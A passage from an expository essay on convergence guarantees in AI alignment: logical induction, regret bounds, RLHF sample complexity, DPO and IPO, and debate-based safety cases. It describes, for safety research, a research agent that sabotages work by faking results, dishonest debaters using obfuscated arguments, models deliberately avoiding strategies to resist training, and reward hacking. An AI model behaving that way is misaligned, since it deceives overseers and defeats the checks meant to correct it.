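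Another is provability induction. Take a sequence of theorems $\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\dots$ that a program can write down quickly, although their proofs may be extremely long. For example, $\varphi_n$ might state that a certain slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 when given the number $n$. Then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}P_n(\varphi_n)=1,$$

where $P_n$ is the price on day $n$. From some day $N$ onwards, the price of the $n$-th sentence is close to a dollar by day $n$, even if the prover needs centuries to run the program. This is a real improvement on a reasoner that prices every sentence at zero until a proof arrives, which also ends up with a probability of 1 for every theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues call such learning "timely", but they note that their definition sets no requirement on how large $N$ may be.

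### Ruining the 23rd day

If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this and illustrate it by setting every price to zero on the 23rd day. A trader could then get a thousand shares of "1 + 1 = 2" for nothing and gain a thousand dollars, but only once, and exploitation requires unlimited gains. The proof takes a trader that exploits one market and writes that market's prices for the altered days into the trader's code. After those days, the modified trader places the same orders in the other market as the original did in the first. Their wealth differs by at most a fixed amount, so the modified trader exploits the other market too.

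Being a logical inductor is a tail property, so it puts no restriction on the prices of any given day. Someone who knows only that a market is a logical inductor can't infer that today's price for "1 + 1 = 2" is higher than today's price for "1 + 1 = 3".

A particular algorithm might still do better than the criterion requires, just as the sample mean does better than an estimator that answers 42. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that meets the criterion. It works through a list of all the traders and gives each a budget and a weight. On day $n$ it merges the first $n$ traders into one large trader, then searches for prices at which the large trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars that day, whichever sentences are true. The large trader's total gain stays below $\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=1$ dollar, so it cannot exploit the market. If any trader on the list could exploit the market,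 the large trader could too, so no trader on the list can.

The proof gives an explicit bound. The trader in position $k$ with a budget of $b$ dollars has weight $2^{-k-b}$, and all the others together cost the large trader at most two dollars, so the trader in position $k$ gains less than $3\cdot2^{k+b}$ dollars. Suppose the hundredth trader on the list has a budget of one dollar, waits until a sentence is on the list of proven statements, and then buys one share of it daily. It gains at least a cent on every day that the price is 99 cents or lower, so the bound allows up to about $7.6\times10^{32}$ such days.

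The order of the list also matters. The construction works with any computable list that includes every trader at least once, so the list could begin with ten billion entries that never trade. The algorithm gives a price of zero to any sentence that the large trader doesn't trade, so with this list it would price every sentence at zero for the first ten billion days.

No other algorithm can remove all the uncertainty about timing. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function gives, for every provable sentence and every $\varepsilon$, a day after which the price stays above $1-\varepsilon$. With such a function, a program could decide whether any given sentence is provable. It would search for a proof and, at the same time, for an $\varepsilon$ and a day after the one the function gives on which the price is $1-\varepsilon$ or less. One search must succeed, because the price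 of an unprovable sentence converges to a value below 1. But no program can decide provability in a theory strong enough to describe computer programs. So no general method can find the day, whereas someone might have worked out the unknown constants in the earlier examples with more effort.

### Limit standards or regret bounds

Garrabrant and colleagues do not recommend their algorithm for practical use, writing that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds". They compare their work to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, in which an ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer can run this predictor, but its basic method of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical induction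 will lead to similar methods for mathematical uncertainty. They also expect reliable systems to be easier to design if engineers can relate their approximations to an algorithm that behaves well in principle.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents for AI alignment, argues that a theory of learning has to establish both what an agent can learn and how fast. If a plan relies on an AI learning human values, its designers need to know that the AI will have enough information to do so "within a practical time frame". Kosoy also objects to optimality on average, because an agent may do well across many possible universes but badly in ours.

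Such a guarantee is usually a regret bound. Regret is the shortfall in reward compared with the best available behaviour. A typical bound limits regret after $T$ steps to $C\sqrt T$ for every environment in some class, so the average shortfall per step is at most $C/\sqrt T$.

One of Kosoy's examples shows that an agent's average regret can tend to zero even when learning takes extremely long. The agent types a password of $n$ binary digits, receives a reward only for the right one, and returns to the start after a wrong one. If it tries every password in turn, it eventually finds the right one and can stay there, so its average regret tends to zero for every $n$. Finding it takes about 540 million attempts on average with 30 digits and $6.3\times10^{29}$ with 100. Kosoy also uses the game to argue against simple regret bounds. The environment takes few bits to describe and few steps to cross,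 but the time to learn it grows exponentially with $n$, so no bound that grows only as a power of those two quantities can hold.

Irreversible mistakes are a more serious obstacle. Suppose that one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 at every later step, the other gives nothing forever, and the agent can press only once. If it presses the first with probability $q$, its expected regret per step is $1-q$ when the first button is the good one and $q$ when the second is. At least one of these regrets is one half or more, however long the agent runs. No useful regret bound can therefore hold over all computable environments, and the standard theorems assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. Kosoy acknowledges that this assumption fails in the real world, where jumping off a cliff is often irreversible. One response is to study environments in which an agent can learn enough about a trap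 before reaching it, but a participant in a discussion of that idea did not expect our world to be one of them.

Kosoy has continued to work on regret bounds, including bounds for models that attach a whole set of probability distributions to each decision. But Kosoy and the defenders of limit standards partly agree. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, and treats it as a useful toy model even though no computer can run it. Kosoy also holds that a theory can improve people's intuitions without any calculation, much as the concepts of heat and entropy help someone who designs engines, and says that a proof of alignment would only reduce the problem to becoming confident in the proof's assumptions. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that speed matters and suggest further research on the trade-off between running time and convergence.

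A regret theorem can also be purely a limit theorem. A comment under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm has vanishing regret in the limit, when averaged over environments according to some natural prior. The claim covers deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks, but the comment adds that nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or the rate of convergence. If rewards are between 0 and 1, regret over a million steps can't exceed a million, so even a bound of $C\sqrt T$ would be vacuous for a run of that length unless $C$ were below 1,000.

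## Learning a reward function from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, is a concrete case of Kosoy's question of whether an AI can learn human values within a practical time. People read pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then trains the language model to write answers with high scores.

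### The Bradley-Terry model

For a given prompt, let $r(y)$ be the true reward of answer $y$. In a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the chance that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference between the rewards:

$$\Pr(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%. At a gap of 10, the worse answer wins about one comparison in 22,000. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this model as the basis of the canonical reward model.

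Adding 5 to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons alone can't determine the rewards. But according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), the best-fitting reward function is unique once the reward of one reference answer is fixed by convention. The gaps between rewards then determine the other rewards.

Maximum likelihood chooses the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. If $y$ wins $k$ of its $n$ comparisons with $y'$, and no other comparisons bear on the pair, the fitted gap is

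$$\hat g=\ln\frac{k}{n-k}.$$

With 80 wins in 100, this is $\ln4\approx1.39$.

The fit is consistent if the model is correct and the comparisons cover the answers. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) expresses coverage for a single prompt as a graph, with a line between any two answers that people have compared. The graph has to be connected. If people compare only A with B and C with D, no amount of data shows whether A is better than C. If they also compare B with C, the differences in reward can be added, so nobody has to compare A with D.

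More data can't correct a wrong model of preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 90% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two figures imply that A beats C 98.8% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons for the three pairs, the fitted probabilities converge to 84%, 84% and 96% instead of the true 90%.

### Three raters who agree

Now suppose the model is correct and people prefer $y$ to $y'$ 80% of the time, so the true gap is 1.39. Three independent raters all choose the same answer with probability

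$$0.8^3+0.2^3=52\%.$$

When every comparison between two responses favors the same one, the likelihood keeps rising as the reward gap between them grows, so the fitted gap is infinite. In one out of 65 such datasets, that infinite gap favors the wrong response.

With ten comparisons, the probability of a unanimous result falls to 11%, and with thirty to about 0.1%. That probability never reaches zero, so the expected error of the fitted gap is infinite at every sample size, even though the estimator is consistent. A developer also needs to estimate many gaps at once, and with thirty comparisons on each of a million such prompts, the raters would still be unanimous on about 1,240 of them. A reward model that shares parameters between prompts may keep these gaps finite, because other comparisons constrain the same parameters.

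Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, use the same 80% example to criticise direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO skips the reward model and fits the language model to the comparisons directly. Its training objective has the same optimum as RLHF when the Bradley-Terry model holds. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model before this training, $g$ is the reward gap and $\tau$ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the optimum satisfies

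$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\,e^{g/\tau}.$$

With $\tau=1$ and a starting model that gives both answers equal probability, a model trained with the true gap gives the worse answer 20% of the time. After three unanimous choices for $y$, the trained model never gives the worse answer, and a larger $\tau$ makes no difference because $g$ is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect this to be less of a problem for RLHF in practice, because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. Stopping a DPO run early also keeps it away from this extreme.

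They propose a different objective, IPO, which uses the preference probability itself in place of the reward gap. A probability can't exceed 1, so a unanimous sample has a limited effect. In the example above, IPO's optimum gives the worse answer 43% of the time if the preference is 80%, and 38% if it appears to be 100%. The bad sample does less harm, but IPO's optimum also differs from the original objective's in the limit of infinite data.

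### The price of a large reward gap

Zhu and colleagues proved a bound for every sample size. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r_\theta=\theta\cdot\phi$, and that the weights $\theta$ and the features $\phi$ have bounded length. If the comparisons cover all the relevant directions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma}\le \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{G}+e^{-G}}.$$

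The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error of the fitted gaps, averaged over the pairs in the dataset, and $G$ is the largest gap the assumptions allow. (The printed lemma has half this exponent, but the proof uses the full one.)

The paper leaves $C$ unspecified, so the bound as stated gives no number. But $C$ is the same for every problem, and working through the proof shows that $C=\sqrt3$ is enough. For 100 features, an error of 0.5 and 95% confidence, the bound then requires about 32,000 comparisons if $G$ is 1 and about 600 billion if $G$ is 10.

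The second figure is too pessimistic, at least for a single pair of answers, where the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about $\sqrt{(2+e^g+e^{-g})/n}$ for the fitted gap.

| True gap | Wins of the worse answer | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 16 |
| 1.39 | 1 in 5 | 25 |
| 5 | 1 in 149 | 602 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,027 | 88,114 |

The number of comparisons grows like $e^g$ here, whereas in the bound it grows like $e^{2G}$. Measuring a gap of 10 still takes many comparisons, because nearly all the information comes from rare upsets. The last row also shows the weakness of the large-sample formula. The expected number of upsets in 88,114 comparisons is four, but there is a 1.8% chance of none, in which case the fitted gap is again infinite.

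A developer usually needs to know which of two good answers is better, and rarely how much better a good answer is than a terrible one. The exponential factor can greatly increase the number of comparisons needed to rank the good answers. Suppose two good answers have rewards of 10 and 9, and a poor one has a reward of 0. If people compare the good answers directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and 29 comparisons are enough for the majority to be right with 95% probability. If people only compare each good answer with the poor one, the better answer loses once in 22,027 comparisons and the other once in 8,104. Telling these rates apart with the same confidence takes about 75,000 comparisons for each good answer.

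Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a similar diagnosis in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. Several earlier methods that collect comparisons during training drew the second answer from a weak reference model, so the first answer nearly always won. Xie and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that the exponential factor might be unavoidable. Chen and colleagues disproved this with SE-POPO, an algorithm whose number of comparisons grows only polynomially with the reward range $R_{\max}$.

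In each round of SE-POPO, a fixed opponent model supplies the second answer in every comparison, and the model trained in that round becomes the next opponent. The algorithm explores answers that might win more comparisons, whereas earlier methods explored answers that might have a high reward. The proof relies on a lemma that applies when the reward of an answer $y$ exceeds the opponent's by at most 1. The gap in reward between the best answer and $y$ is then at most $20R_{\max}$ times the gap in their win rates against that opponent. For a reward range of 10, this factor is 200, while the earlier way of converting win rates into rewards can give a factor of about 22,000. The improvement depends on collecting new comparisons as the model improves, so it doesn't help a developer with a fixed dataset.

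With fixed data, the order of the answers may still be easier to learn than the gaps between their rewards. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) measures a reward model by how often it ranks two answers correctly, so an estimation error matters only if it exceeds the true gap. The paper cites a result by Pukdee and colleagues that the required sample size depends on the size of the gaps and on how well the comparisons connect the answers. A chain of comparisons connects answers poorly. If eleven answers are arranged in a row and people compare only neighbours, the error in the estimated gap between the first and last answers is typically about three times the error between two neighbours.

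### When the highest fitted reward is a mistake

An accurate average over the compared pairs doesn't guarantee a good choice of answer. Zhu and colleagues prove this with four answers:

| Answer | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The reward model's features force A's reward minus D's to equal B's reward minus C's. The true value of this difference is −1. The dataset has $n-1$ comparisons between A and B and one between B and C.

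B wins that single comparison with probability 27%. When it does, the fit makes the difference positive, ranks A above D and B above C, and leads the language model to choose A or B. Either choice loses at least 1 compared with D. The expected loss is at least 0.1 however large $n$ is, because increasing $n$ only adds comparisons between A and B.

Maximum likelihood is still consistent if the mix of comparisons stays fixed as the dataset grows. Here the share of comparisons between B and C is $1/n$, which goes to zero. If that share were always 1%, a dataset of 10,000 would contain about 100 such comparisons, and the chance that B won most of them would be about one in a million. A developer can't tell from the size of a single dataset which of these two sequences it belongs to, but can count the comparisons of each kind.

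Zhu and colleagues analyse a remedy called pessimism. For each policy (a rule for choosing answers), it finds the lowest value still plausible given the data, then picks the policy with the highest such value. In the example, the comparisons between A and B also measure how much better D is than C, so the margin of error for D shrinks as $n$ grows. The margin for A and B stays large because it depends on one comparison. The pessimistic policy therefore chooses C or D and loses at most 0.1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its loss is at most $C\ln(1/\delta)/\sqrt n$, for some constant $C$.

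Pessimism leads to a worse choice when the rarely compared answer really is good. If the difference were +1 instead of −1, A would be the best answer, but the pessimistic policy would still choose C or D and lose about 1 or more. The general theorem is consistent with this, since its bound on the loss is weaker when the data cover the best policy poorly.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to DPO. The method trains several language models on separate parts of the data and combines them to favour answers on which they agree. For a finite table of prompts and answers, its guarantee requires the data to cover only one good policy, whereas the guarantees for DPO require coverage of every policy DPO might choose.

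### Reward functions a learner can learn

These calculations for linear rewards assume that the right features are already known. In practice, developers often train the features as well. For such nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove a bound in which one error term doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, and they leave removing it as an open problem. They also show that the true parameters minimise the loss when there are infinitely many comparisons, but their bound can't establish that any finite dataset brings the fitted parameters close to the true ones.

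*Beyond RLHF* (2025) avoids this difficulty by assuming a finite class $\Pi$ of language models that contains the target. It treats the preference data as information about the target model's own probabilities and bounds how far the trained model's answers differ from the target's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the KL divergence between the two, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, is at most a constant times

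$$\frac{C_\Pi}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $C_\Pi$ measures how well the data cover the target's answers, and $\gamma$ now describes how strongly people's choices reflect the target's probabilities. The hidden constant depends on the range of the rewards. For the earlier network with a billion 64-bit parameters, $\ln|\Pi|$ is about 44 billion. Even if every other factor were 1, lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 440 billion comparisons.

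Some infinite classes are learnable too, and Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) work out which in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*. In their setting, each answer is either good or bad. A reference model writes $k$ candidate answers to a prompt, and the learner has to pick a good one. On average, at least a share $\gamma$ of the model's answers is good. If $\gamma$ is 10%, 47 candidates are enough for at least one to be good 99% of the time. Each training example is a prompt with $k$ candidates, each correctly labeled as good or bad.

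Hanneke and colleagues proved that a reward class is learnable if and only if a quantity they call the alignment dimension, a relative of the VC dimension, is finite. The definition uses triples, each made up of a prompt and two answers. The class shatters a set of triples if, for every way of marking one answer in each triple, it contains a reward function that rates the marked answers good and the others bad. The alignment dimension is the largest $d$ for which the class shatters some set of $d$ triples. When this dimension is finite, their method learns to compare two answers and then runs a tournament among the candidates.

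Their definition of learnability is uniform. The sufficient number of examples may depend on $k$ and on the desired accuracy and confidence, but it has to work for every true reward function in the class, every distribution of prompts and every reference model that meets the condition on $\gamma$. Yet any reward model with a billion 64-bit parameters passes the test of finite dimension, because shattering $d$ triples takes $2^d$ different reward functions, so $d$ can't exceed 64 billion. Knowing that the dimension is finite therefore doesn't tell a developer whether a million examples are enough.

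### Low reward error and high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) study what a low reward error implies about the policy that is best under the learned reward. They measure the error as an average over a data distribution $D$, and the policy's regret under the true reward.

One of their results is reassuring. If $D$ gives every option some probability, then

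$$\forall L>0\;\;\exists\varepsilon>0\;\;\forall\hat r:\quad \mathrm{err}_D(\hat r)\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{regret}(\hat r)\le L.$$

So regret vanishes as the reward error goes to zero. But $\varepsilon$ comes after $D$ in the order of the quantifiers, and may depend on it. When the error is fixed first, the result is the opposite:

$$\forall\varepsilon>0\;\;\exists D\;\;\exists\hat r:\quad \mathrm{err}_D(\hat r)\le\varepsilon\;\text{ and }\;\mathrm{regret}(\hat r)\ge L.$$

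This holds for any $L$ that some bad policy can reach.

The case of a single prompt with finitely many answers and rewards from 0 to 1 shows why both are true. Let $p$ be the smallest probability that $D$ gives to any answer. If the average error is $\varepsilon$, the errors on any two answers add up to at most $\varepsilon/p$. A worse answer can look better than the best one only if the errors on the two add up to at least the difference in their true rewards. The regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon/p$, which goes to zero with $\varepsilon$.

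For the second result, take an answer $b$ with a true reward of 0 and a probability under $D$ slightly below $\varepsilon$. Define $\hat r$ to be correct on every other answer and just above 1 on $b$. The average error is then at most $\varepsilon$, but $b$ has the highest learned reward, so the policy chooses it and gets a true reward of 0.

With 1,000 equally likely answers, an error of 0.0001 keeps the regret below 0.1, but an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 10, which is vacuous. Changing $D$ helps little if most of the answers are bad, because at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1% or more, and any of the rest can serve as $b$. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can write about $10^{470}$ different 100-token answers, so the reassuring result gives no usable error target for such a model without further assumptions.

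The second theorem shows that a low average error can't rule out this fault, but not that training will return a reward function that has it. Training a policy also makes overrated answers matter more than they do in the average, because it shifts the policy toward answers with a high learned reward. A penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this shift. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for models trained with such a penalty, the gap between training on the true reward and training on a learned one grows as the reward error increases and as the penalty weakens.

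They also prove, under assumptions they describe as mild, that when several reward models are averaged, the error falls like one over the square root of their number. This result describes a limit as the number of reward models grows, and averaging can't remove an error that all of them share. If every reward model in the four-answer example learned from the same upset between B and C, averaging them would still rank A above D.

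Rare answers are also a problem for another result in the same paper. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate in advance how much reward a language model could gain from training, using only answers sampled from the untrained model. They prove that the estimator is consistent and report fast convergence in experiments on safety and summarisation. But suppose that one answer in a million has a reward of 1, the rest have a reward of 0, and the penalty strength is 0.05. The optimal trained model gives the rare answer 99.8% of the time, so the true gain is 0.998. A sample of 10,000 answers has a 99% chance of missing the rare answer, as in the insurer's case, and the estimated gain is then zero.

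### Rare prompts

The same difficulty arises when the prompt is rare. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, gives a lower bound with explicit constants, from which one can calculate a sample size. Let $\alpha$ be the share of prompts that belong to a rare group. Imagine two possible worlds that differ only in which of two answers is better on this group. In both worlds, people choose the better answer with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, and comparisons on other prompts don't help to tell the worlds apart. Let $\gamma$ be the average reward lost by answering as if in the wrong world. After $n$ comparisons on randomly drawn prompts, any learner's expected loss in at least one of the worlds is at least

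$$\frac\gamma4\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa},\qquad \kappa=2\varepsilon\ln\frac{1+2\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The argument is that only about $n\alpha$ comparisons fall in the rare group, and each gives a limited amount of information, $\kappa$, about which world is the real one. To guarantee a loss of at most 1% of $\gamma$, the learner needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 25}{\alpha\kappa}.$$

If people choose the better answer 80% of the time, $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 and $\kappa$ is 0.832.

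| Share of rare prompts | Better answer wins 80% | Better answer wins 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 38,700 comparisons | 1.6 million |
| 1 in a million | 3.87 million | 160 million |

These numbers are necessary but may not be sufficient, and they assume an easy case in which one fact settles the whole rare group. If the group contained many unrelated prompts, the learner would have to learn about each one separately.

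Gaikwad describes the feedback on the rare group as systematically biased, but the calculation fits only noisy feedback that favours the better answer in both worlds. If the feedback favoured the better answer in one world and the worse answer in the other, the two worlds would produce identical data, and no number of comparisons could distinguish them.

Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ can't exceed $\alpha$. If the rare group makes up one prompt in 10,000, getting all of those prompts wrong lowers the average reward by at most 0.0001, which a developer who looks only at averages will hardly notice. The bound therefore matters most when mistakes on rare prompts do harm far out of proportion to their effect on the average reward.

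Other lower bounds also depend on what a limited sample leaves out. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proves one for a fixed budget of comparisons, in a model where the labels depend only on the rewards of the answers compared. The bound depends on how noisy the labels are relative to the variation in the true rewards. Nayebi (2026), *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies a group of humans and AI systems that exchange messages until they agree on how good each outcome is. For a family of protocols in which the participants sample from each other's beliefs, some pair whose beliefs differ by only $\nu$ needs on the order of $1/\nu$ samples before the first message.

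Nayebi concludes from this that "reward hacking is globally inevitable". The conclusion is stronger than the proposition, which shows that every protocol of this kind has some task on which it needs many samples. The proposition doesn't show that a particular AI system faces such a task or will exploit its reward on one.

Both Gaikwad and Nayebi recommend concentrating human effort on the prompts or situations that matter most. Gaikwad calculates the benefit for a developer who has a perfect test for whether a prompt belongs to the rare group. If people choose the better answer 80% of the time, about 26 comparisons on such prompts reduce the expected loss to 1% of $\gamma$. If one prompt in 10,000 is in the rare group, finding them takes about 256,000 random draws, but people only have to label the 26. A developer who can write such prompts doesn't need the random draws, but both methods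 require someone to know what kind of prompt to look for.

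## Debate training and the UK AI Security Institute's safety case

Training on human comparisons works only if people can tell which of two answers is better. Debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions where people can't tell without help. It is also the basis of the most detailed attempt so far to use a theorem about training to argue that a trained system is safe.

### A game meant to reward honesty

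In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models through debate. One model answers a question and defends its answer, another looks for flaws in it, and a human judge decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, and training adjusts both models to win more often.

In a recursive debate, the defending model splits its claim into subclaims, the opponent disputes one of them, and they repeat the process on the disputed subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a person to check. If every claim splits into ten and this repeats for six levels, the full argument has a million basic steps, but the judge checks only one. A debate about a large change to a program might end in a dispute over which version of a library is in use, which a person can check without understanding the program.

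A false answer has to rest on a false subclaim at every level, so an opponent that can always find it will win. But real models have limited computing power, and a dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw is too hard to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater claims that the product of two huge primes is itself prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that a factor exists, but to find the right range they would have to factor the number, and a widely used encryption system is secure only if that is infeasible. If there are six levels, with ten ranges at each, an opponent that picks ranges at random finds the flaw once in a million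 debates.

### A proof about training and evidence that training got there

The UK's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, made debate the first example in its 2025 alignment agenda, which aims at asymptotic guarantees. The resources it has in mind include good human data, training time and network capacity. In symbols, such a guarantee has the form

$$\exists R\;\;\forall r\ge R:\quad\text{a system trained with resources } r \text{ meets the specification}.$$

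Like the sample size $N$ in the definition of consistency, $R$ may be unknown. UK AISI wants such proofs because tests of current models may be too weak to establish safety, while full formal verification may be too hard. Jacob Pfau, who works on the institute's alignment team, calls this approach a middle ground. He explains in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that researchers would prove that an algorithm has a safety property once it has converged, and then collect evidence that it has converged. So the institute doesn't treat the proof as sufficient, and it says in its agenda that safety cases of this type are still a long way off.

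A developer writes a safety case to set out the evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and to explain how the evidence supports that conclusion. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. They would have to defend four claims:

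1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, so neither model could gain much by switching to any other policy.
2. At every such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly larger $\varepsilon$.
4. In this setting, an agent with error rate $\varepsilon$ can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

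A theorem about debate would support claim 2. Such a theorem is more useful than a consistency theorem because a single finite run can satisfy its condition. If a trained pair of models is close enough to equilibrium, the conclusion holds for that pair. The theorem doesn't cover pairs further from equilibrium, so applying it to a trained pair depends entirely on claim 1.

### Has training reached an equilibrium?

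Buhl and colleagues divide claim 1 into three parts. First, an efficient pair of models at equilibrium must exist, which a proof could establish. Second, training must have converged to a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either model. Third, this local equilibrium must be close to a global one.

The proposed evidence for the local equilibrium is that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look roughly reasonable. Diminishing returns alone are weak evidence, as the long plateaus in the grokking experiments show. They are harder to interpret in a game because both players are changing. Two players of rock-paper-scissors who keep adapting to each other can break even on average while their strategies cycle. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) makes the same point about language models in self-play, where a stable reward doesn't show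 that learning has settled, because both debaters may still be changing their strategies.

Buhl and colleagues cite a result about Stackelberg games, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds, to argue that training can find the global equilibrium. If the game is small enough to write out as a table of strategies and payoffs, a computer can find an equilibrium in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. They call this weak evidence, since debate is not such a game. Even a table with one row for each possible 100-token answer would be far too large for any computer.

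They also think the constants or exponents for debate may be bad. A model may know something through heuristics learned from many examples, and turning that knowledge into a deductive argument could take a very large tree. Gradient descent might also stop at a local minimum, and they have no good evidence against this. They guess that the main obstacle would be a model that deliberately avoids some strategies so that training can't reinforce them, but they leave the evidence box for this guess blank.

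One of the checks they suggest would apply directly to a trained pair. The developer freezes the defending model and continues to train its opponent. If the defender's reward falls a lot, the pair was not near an equilibrium. If it doesn't fall, there may be no better strategy for the opponent, or the extra training may have failed to find one.

### Prover-estimator debate

Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch for a form of debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim to continue with and bets on whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.

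In the example with the huge number, the estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing the factor. The prover can't identify the right range either, so it will usually pick one where the estimate is only ten percentage points off. After another round like this, the estimate is off by one point. The prover's reward is proportional to the estimator's error, so it gets very little reward for obfuscation.

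Prover-estimator debate rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but not less safe. An argument is stable if small errors in the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. More precisely, a step of an argument is $s$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $e$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $s\,e$. Suppose a claim is true if most of the published studies support it, and two thirds of them do. An adversary has to overturn a quarter of the supporting studies to remove the majority, so $s=4$. If only 50 out of 99 studies support the claim, overturning any one of the 50 is enough, so $s=50$.

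For debates with $d$ levels, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$\alpha<\frac{\varepsilon}{s^{d+1}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\Pr(\text{the prover's answer is correct})>1-5\varepsilon,$$

where $\alpha$ is how far each model's expected payoff may fall short of the best it could get. Here the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds. The theorem also assumes that some available prover can answer every subclaim correctly, and that its argument is stable, each on all but a fraction $\varepsilon/s^{d+1}$ of questions.

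These conditions are demanding. For an error rate below 5%, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. With $s=4$ and five levels, $\alpha$ must be below $0.01/4^6$, or about 0.0000024, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. Measuring an average payoff that precisely with 95% confidence would take about 1.2 trillion debates by Hoeffding's inequality, though fewer would be enough if the payoffs varied little. The two assumptions may fail on at most one question in 409,600. With ten levels, the limit on $\alpha$ falls to about 2.4 billionths. A pair of models that misses these targets may still be honest, but the theorem no longer shows that it is. A training curve that looks flat can't show that a pair meets the targets.

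Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a developer could tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has succeeded. An honest prover with a stable argument can earn at least $1/s^{d+1}$ on average, whatever the estimator does. If a prover is often wrong, some estimator holds its payoff clearly below that level. But the theorem guarantees only that such an estimator exists. A dishonest prover might earn as much as an honest one against the estimator that training produced, so the payoff is informative only if that estimator is nearly optimal.

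The proof doesn't give a way to train such an estimator. It builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities wherever the prover could distinguish them from the truth. The paper notes that this procedure "cannot be run", because every correction needs access to the truth, which would take exponential computing power. The proof does bound the size of the finished estimator, but the bound contains an unspecified constant and a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per step. The paper treats $q$ as fixed, so this factor doesn't affect how the bound grows with problem size, but it is about a billion for ten subclaims and about $10^{89}$ for the 99 studies.

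The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The error came from how the preprint defined stability.

### Catching a false claim by sampling

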